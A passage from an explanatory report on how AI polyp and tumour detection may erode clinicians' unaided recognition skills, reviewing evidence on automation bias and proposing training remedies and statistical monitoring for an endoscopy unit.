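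The argument is weak for colonoscopy at present. A flat polyp looks the same as it did before computer-aided detection (CADe), and clinicians still have to see it to remove it. A better screening test could make the skill of spotting polyps less important, but a hospital that let the skill decline in anticipation would be taking a risk with its current patients.

### A collective problem

Even if the skill is worth keeping, clinicians may find it hard to keep. Tsim and colleagues point out that each decision to hand a task to AI can be reasonable, even though together these decisions erode the skill. In the earlier example, switching CADe off for one patient lowers the chance of finding an adenoma from 34% to 28%, even if the clinician has lost no skill yet. That patient faces a higher risk of a missed adenoma, while the benefit of the clinician's practice goes to patients she may see months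 later, when the software fails. A conscientious clinician therefore has a good reason to leave CADe on every time.

Some of the benefit also goes to people she will never treat. Experienced clinicians teach trainees, and experts mark the images that developers use to build and test CADe. If every hospital leaves this expertise for others to maintain, too few people may eventually be able to teach beginners or notice that a new version of the software is worse. Economists call a shared resource that people can use up in this way a commons, and *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) applies the idea to professional expertise and how it is renewed. Gutoreva and colleagues cite a related fear that regaining independent judgement could become prohibitively expensive.

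Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that the firms behind chatbots have no apparent economic incentive to reduce people's reliance on them, and call for public information campaigns and regulation. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found only 10 on threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss relevant work, and much of the research on deskilling appears in medical journals. But the people who design AI systems seem to have paid deskilling little attention.

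*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) focuses more on the individual. It considers the worry that people will always delegate the same narrow skill first, because doing so frees the most time for harder decisions. It says there is no sure way to prevent this, but suggests that people who reflect on their character and judgement may notice which abilities they are losing.

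Reflection is unlikely to be enough, because the AI can keep people's results good while their skill declines. Willpower can still help, since a clinician can search carefully before she looks at any of the AI's boxes, with no downside for her patients except perhaps a short delay. But she cannot decide on her own how often the hospital runs the software or whether it tracks her unaided results.

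## How training and tool design can preserve recognition

People may lose the ability to recognise problems unaided because they search less when they expect a prompt, get too little practice, learn the software's mistakes, or have no way to tell that their skill is declining. These causes call for different remedies. Researchers have tested several remedies while people were using the AI, but a test of unaided recognition must measure how people perform without it.

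### Judging first

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram and records what she found before she sees the software's marks. She practises a complete unaided reading, and the AI cannot influence her first answer. AHRQ describes a supporting finding from memory research, called the generation effect, that people remember information better if they produced it themselves than if they read it.

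People can find it very hard to reject an AI's answer, even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

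Cognitive forcing functions are design features that hide the AI's answer for a time or require the user to answer first. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations of the AI's reasoning have. But in a 373-participant study of decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such features failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

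These experiments measured decisions people made with the AI's help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested forcing functions in AI-assisted writing and found that people who had them reported a greater effect on their critical thinking than people who did not. This effect was self-reported, so it does not show that people could do more without the AI.

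If people judge an image properly before seeing the AI's marks, they should stay in practice, because they still do the whole task. But in the eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, people looked at less of the image when they knew that marks would follow. A system could discourage this by requiring specific locations and a confidence rating before it shows any marks.

Colonoscopy has no natural point at which the clinician gives her answer. The software could withhold its alerts while she inspects one stretch of bowel, then show her anything she passed over so that she can go back. This would lengthen the examination, and she might not find the same spot again.

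In breast screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram, but a hospital can let AI replace one of them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which this halved the number of independent readings by people and found about as many cancers, although 38% more cases went to arbitration. The remaining radiologist still works unaided, but with half as many readings to share, each radiologist gets less practice unless she reads more patients' mammograms or the hospital employs fewer radiologists.

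The same study suggests that seeing the AI's opinion first does not always make people defer to it. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader than with a person (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

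### Unaided sessions

El Tarhouny and Farghaly recommend that hospitals schedule practice sessions without any digital aids, and accept some inefficiency and risk as part of trainees' learning. This is the most direct answer to a lack of practice, but it is an opinion, and the colonoscopy studies give it mixed support. Clinicians in both Poland and Japan regularly worked without CADe, but unaided detection fell only in Poland. Although neither study was designed to test unaided sessions as a remedy, the Polish result suggests that switching the software off achieves little if people search less carefully on those days.

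Real patients examined in unaided sessions also lose the benefit of the software. Suppose a unit does 4,000 colonoscopies a year and finds adenomas in 34% of patients with CADe and 28% without it. If it switches the software off for one patient in five, it will find adenomas in about 48 fewer patients a year. Many of those adenomas would be small, but it is hard to ask a patient to accept a less thorough examination so that her doctor can practise.

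How much patients lose from unaided sessions depends on how much the software helps in that unit. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues cite an analysis of non-randomised studies in everyday practice that found no improvement in detection with CADe. In a unit where that was true, patients would lose nothing from unaided sessions, but the unit would have little reason to use the software.

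Clinicians can practise on recorded cases without any risk to patients. They can see dozens of flat polyps in half an hour and find out straight away whether they missed any. But in a recording, someone else has already steered the camera to where the polyp is visible, so clinicians practise noticing and identifying it on the screen, but not looking behind the fold that hid it. They also know that they are taking part in an exercise. A simulator that let them steer the camera would help with the first problem, but its polyps and folds would have to look realistic enough for the skill to carry over.

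Recordings can replace much of the unaided practice, but probably not all of it. For the rest, a unit could have an assistant watch the software's boxes on a second screen, hidden from the clinician, and speak up only if the clinician is about to leave a marked area without examining it. The clinician would still search unaided, and the patient would keep most of the software's benefit. However, this would occupy the assistant's attention, and the clinician may relax a little, knowing that someone will warn her.

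### Prompts that arrive late or fade away

A good teacher gives a beginner a lot of help and withdraws it as she improves. Tsim and colleagues describe this as the normal way of learning from human experts, and contrast it with learning from AI, which tends to remain available. Their framework sorts tasks by what the learner and the AI can each do. The learner should do a task more independently as her knowledge grows, so she might still use AI prompts to find flat polyps after she has stopped using them for large ones.

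Developers could gradually reduce CADe's help by making its boxes appear later. In the experiment with short colonoscopy videos, the software typically marked a polyp almost two seconds before people working alone responded to it. If the boxes appeared two seconds later, clinicians would respond first to roughly half of the polyps, and the boxes would mainly help with those they were slow to find. But a polyp may leave the screen before its box appears, so developers would have to measure how often that happens before anyone used a delay with patients.

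The most relevant evidence comes from lung-scan experiments by He and colleagues. These showed that novices can keep what they learn from AI after it is withdrawn, but did not show that withdrawing it gradually works better than doing so all at once.

Less help is not always better. In a study summarised in *AI Watchdog*, people relied least on an AI's wrong answers when it showed its complete solution, more when it showed part of the solution, and most when it gave no explanation. A faint or partial prompt could give people less to check without giving them more reason to think for themselves.

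### Practice on cases the AI missed

If clinicians come to miss the same problems as the AI, more practice on ordinary cases may not help much. They need practice on cases the AI missed. A unit can collect these by saving the video whenever a clinician finds a polyp that the software did not mark. This leaves out polyps that both the clinician and the software missed, so the collection should also include some found in a second examination.

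People do not reliably catch an AI's errors without such practice. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. *From authoring to editing* proposes that students review AI-written notes for mistakes, omissions and invented details. This trains them to check what the AI has produced, but when CADe misses a polyp there is no output to check, so clinicians should practise on the video itself, without boxes.

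The evidence that this would protect unaided skill is indirect. The warnings in Vicente and Matute's experiments seemed to reduce the errors that persisted after the AI was gone. Specific examples might work better than a general warning, but they could also make people distrust the AI too much. Mori and colleagues describe "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes then ignore its correct advice. Clinicians who practise only on the AI's failures may overestimate how often it fails, so the exercises should include its successes too. The collection also needs updating whenever a new version of the software misses different things.

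### Rapid perceptual training

Perceptual training can make up for the practice trainees lose when AI draws a box around abnormalities they would once have found themselves. *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* describes a training module that works like adaptive flashcards. The learner sees an image of tissue and classifies it as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormality. The program uses her speed and accuracy to decide how soon to show each category again, with at least three other images in between. It stops showing a category once she has identified it correctly three times in a row within a time limit.

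This training can work quickly. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* cites an experiment in which the five best performers approached expert level within an hour, though the task offered only two answers. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, novices who trained over four sessions got better at finding tumours in X-rays they had not seen before. One group saw 30 normal and abnormal images six times each, and another saw 60 three times each. Both groups improved by similar amounts on new images, even though some of what they learned applied only to the training images.

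The best evidence of improved unaided performance comes from this kind of training, because people take the tests without AI. But they usually know what they are looking for. The novices in the X-ray experiment had to say which of two images contained a tumour, so there was always one to find. *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching* describes a module on 47 diagnoses in which students saw four pictures and answered questions such as which one showed rosacea. Students could tell from the question which knowledge to use, as people could from Gick and Holyoak's hint. The study also had no control group.

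A training module for polyps should therefore include long stretches of normal bowel, withhold the number of clips that contain a polyp, and make the clinician search before it shows her the answer. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reviews research on simpler visual tasks in which people learned from certain training only when they directed their attention to part of the image. The clinician might learn little from watching a video with boxes already drawn around the polyps.

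Preparing the images takes the most work, since experts have to agree on the right answer for each one. After that, many hospitals can share them. It is still uncertain whether an hour of training preserves an experienced clinician's recognition skills through a year of work with CADe.

### Test targets and simulator sessions

Inserting fake weapons into baggage scans is meant to counter inattention. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and the fakes give inspectors more to find. They also let the airport calculate a hit rate. Sissi, the inspector in the philosopher Vaesen's example, is fictional, so her success is not evidence that the method works. It might keep people alert only while they expect targets, in which case their performance would fall again when the fakes stopped.

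A radiology department could insert old scans with confirmed tumours and hide the software's marks on some of them. Radiologists would learn from experience that an unmarked scan can still contain a cancer. The department would have to identify each inserted scan before anyone contacted a patient about it, and radiologists would spend time reading scans that don't directly help a patient. In live colonoscopy, a fake polyp on the screen could distract the clinician from a real one, so it is safer to add test polyps to recorded examinations.

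Airlines regularly send pilots to the simulator to practise things they seldom do in flight. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied had more trouble diagnosing faults and keeping track of where they were than flying by hand, so sessions that mainly repeated manual landings would give them little practice in their weaker skills. Similarly, clinicians may need more practice finding flat polyps and carefully inspecting difficult folds than spotting obvious polyps.

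The right interval between practice sessions is uncertain. The decline that Mengelkoch and colleagues found after four months without flying suggests that yearly sessions might be too infrequent for someone with no other practice. A clinician who uses CADe still examines patients, so she might need sessions less often. Sessions are also hard to keep surprising. If pilots know that every session includes a failed instrument, they will look for one, and the session no longer tests whether they would notice it on an ordinary flight.

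The evidence for all these measures is weaker than the case for trying them:

| Measure | Main cause it addresses | Evidence that it protects lasting unaided skill |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Deferring to the AI, lack of practice | Indirect: experiments tested decisions with AI present, with mixed results |
| Unaided sessions | Lack of practice | A recommendation; colonoscopy studies give mixed support |
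| Delayed or fading prompts | Waiting for the prompt | Indirect: novices kept their gains after losing AI, but nobody faded it |
| Cases the AI missed | Learning the AI's errors | A recommendation; warnings helped in short experiments |
| Perceptual training | Lack of practice | Tests without AI show gains for novices soon after training |
| Inserted test targets | Inattention | A recommendation, by analogy with baggage screening |
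| Recurrent simulator practice | Forgetting rarely used skills | Indirect: pilots lost mental skills after months without flying |

### What professional bodies and educators propose

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published its curriculum on AI in 2026. Mori and colleagues describe how a task force of 25 drafted six statements and a larger group voted on them. All six passed easily:

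| Statement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Clinicians who use AI need basic competence in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| They need to understand the basic concepts of AI | 90% |
| Educational programmes should include practical training with approved systems | 99% |
| Clinicians should know about biases such as automation bias | 93% |
| Training should teach them not to rely exclusively on AI | 97% |
| Units should monitor indicators such as the adenoma detection rate (ADR) before, during and after the introduction of AI | 92% |

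The votes show agreement among experts, not evidence of effectiveness. The task force could not grade the evidence in the usual way because there were too few prospective studies, and it found no study of how to train people to interact better with AI. Its suggestions for reducing automation bias include fewer false alarms and a lighter mental load for clinicians. It does not say how much unaided practice clinicians need or when trainees should start using AI, although the first statement suggests that they should learn the basics before they do.

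Abdulnour and colleagues propose a method called DEFT-AI for doctors who supervise trainees. *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides from the US health system Ochsner, explains the steps. The supervisor first asks how the trainee reasoned and what she asked the AI (diagnosis), then what supports or contradicts the conclusion and whether she read the AI's sources (evidence). Next, he has her consider where her reasoning differed from the AI's and which was right (feedback). Finally, he teaches both clinical reasoning and the use of AI (teaching), and advises her on using it safely (AI recommendation). The American allergy academy, AAAAI, recommends the method to its educators, and UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* presents it as a way to prevent deskilling.

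DEFT-AI suits chatbots better than CADe, because a supervisor can discuss one difficult diagnosis for several minutes but not every box CADe draws during a colonoscopy. The supervisor could ask the same questions afterwards, using a recording of a polyp that the trainee missed. The main strength of DEFT-AI is that the supervisor hears whether the trainee had any independent reasoning. Guidance reported by the AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, advises thinking about a case before consulting the AI, which would give the trainee more to say.

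The 2026 *Nature Medicine* article on never-skilling proposes three phases of training. As Developments Today explains, students first show that they can reason without AI, then learn when to trust it, and only then use it in supervised clinical work. Nan Liu, a co-author of the article, told Cottingham that the second phase should include exercises in which students find and correct the AI's errors. Two other papers support the first phase. *AI In Dental Education* says the central failure to avoid is letting students progress without independent competence, and *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that trainees should perhaps have no access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence.

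Others disagree about when students should start using AI. Laurah Turner, who is responsible for AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical college, told Cottingham that students there use AI in exercises from their first year. She thinks AI harms skills when it replaces mental effort and may improve them when it demands effort, but says nobody has yet compared the two properly. Experiments by He and colleagues also count against a strict ban for beginners, at least for reading images, because novices learned from AI that showed them where to look. The *Nature Medicine* proposal, however, is mainly about clinical reasoning, where an AI's finished answer may leave a student with less to learn from.

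Tsim and colleagues object to fixed phases for a different reason. They argue that earlier work on deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling, including the *Nature Medicine* article and a 2026 article by Keren, Desai and West, focuses on solutions for a whole group of trainees at once. A trainee may be ready to use AI for one task but not another, so Tsim and colleagues would decide task by task. This approach fits the uneven way people acquire expertise, but it depends on trainees judging their own abilities well. In a study they cite, between 95% and 98% of first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with virtual patients, so an outside test would be a safer basis for the decision.

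Doctors who have finished training face a similar problem. *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026), from ACCME, which accredits continuing education for US doctors, summarises a *JAMA* viewpoint by its head, Graham McMahon. He sees promise in AI that teaches doctors while they care for patients, but warns that fluent answers can make them overestimate their understanding.

### Monitoring for loss

Mori and colleagues say that a unit might need a period without AI to see how it has affected clinicians' abilities, and might stop using it if it has done harm. The difficulty is to measure those abilities precisely enough. Suppose a unit wants to know whether the unaided ADR has fallen from 28% to 22%, as it did in Poland. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level, it needs about this many unaided examinations in each period:

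n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.28 and p₂ = 0.22, this is 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0036, or about 810 examinations in each period. A clinician who does 400 colonoscopies a year, 80 of them unaided, would need about ten years after the software arrived to reach that number. With 100 examinations in each period, the test would reliably detect only a fall from 28% to about 12% or lower.

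The Norwegian trial shows how much individual results can vary. Pedersen and colleagues report that one experienced clinician found polyps of at least 5 mm in 36.1% of 216 patients before using CADe and 28.5% of 260 patients afterwards. This drop is larger than the one in Poland, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that big about 8% of the time. Another clinician's rate almost doubled, from 14.3% to 27.7%, but the second figure came from only 47 patients.

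Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per period in each experience group, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The formula gives about 1,370 per period, so the planned number was enough only if they combined the two groups.

A unit can reach these numbers by pooling its clinicians' results, as long as each clinician does a similar share of the examinations in both periods. In the less experienced Norwegian group, those shares differed between periods.

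Standard test sets are much more efficient for testing individuals, because every polyp is known in advance. By the same formula, detecting a fall in one clinician's hit rate from 80% to 60% would take about 80 clips with a polyp. With 80 normal clips added and ten seconds per clip, the test would take less than half an hour. Finding out whether she had become worse at recognising polyps or only more cautious about reporting them would take several times as many clips, but these could be spread over several sessions.

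Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If a unit tests 12 clinicians twice a year at the 5% level, about one of the 24 results will appear to show a change even if nobody's skill has changed. The unit should therefore retest anyone who scores poorly before drawing conclusions.

Clinicians may hide their doubts if they think the results could count against them. Greengrass proposes that hospitals keep records meant for learning separate from those used to judge competence, and add periodic tests without AI as an independent check. He designed this for diagnostic reasoning, but the concern also applies to detecting polyps. A clinician who expects punishment for misses might report every doubtful fold, which would raise her hit rate and hide a decline in her ability to tell polyps from normal folds. A hospital cannot promise to ignore a result that shows patients are at risk, so it should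 say beforehand which results would lead to action and what that action would be.

### A programme for one unit

For example, a unit with 12 clinicians who together do 4,000 colonoscopies a year could get a baseline before installing CADe by recording three months of ordinary work, about 1,000 examinations, and testing every clinician on 80 polyp clips and 80 normal ones. A unit that already uses the software can no longer get a clean baseline, but it can still start testing.

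After installation, one list in five, chosen at random, uses the second-screen arrangement, while CADe works normally on the others. On those selected, the assistant records which adenomas the clinician noticed before any warning. This produces about 800 first searches a year, enough to detect a six-point fall from the baseline.

Each clinician also spends 20 minutes a month on recorded clips with immediate feedback. The clips include polyps the software missed, harmless tissue it marked, and plenty of normal bowel. Twice a year, she takes a new version of the test without AI. The practice and tests take about 60 hours of clinicians' time a year across the unit, plus the time to prepare the clips. Trainees start with the clips and with supervised examinations without boxes. Once they reach an agreed score, they begin using CADe and follow the same schedule as everyone else.

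| Measurement | Good sign | Response to a bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients in whom the clinician notices an adenoma before any warning | Stays near the baseline | Check inspection times and whether the patients have changed |
| Hit and false-alarm rates on the test | Discrimination (d′) holds steady | Retest, then give more practice if d′ has fallen, or feedback on caution if only the threshold has moved |
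| Hit rate on polyps the AI missed | Does not fall | Add more of these cases to the monthly practice |
| Inspection time, excluding time spent removing polyps | No shorter than before | Show clinicians their times |
| ADR on lists with CADe | Higher than the baseline | Reconsider whether to use the software |

The clinicians might have kept their skills without the programme, so steady results would not prove that it worked. To test this, the unit could randomly choose six clinicians to start the monthly practice at once and have the other six start a year later. All 12 would take the same tests. With only six people in each group, the unit could detect only a large difference, so several units would need to run the programme together and combine their results. If the first group's scores held steady throughout, while the second group's fell during the wait and recovered once practice began,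 the practice would be the most likely reason.
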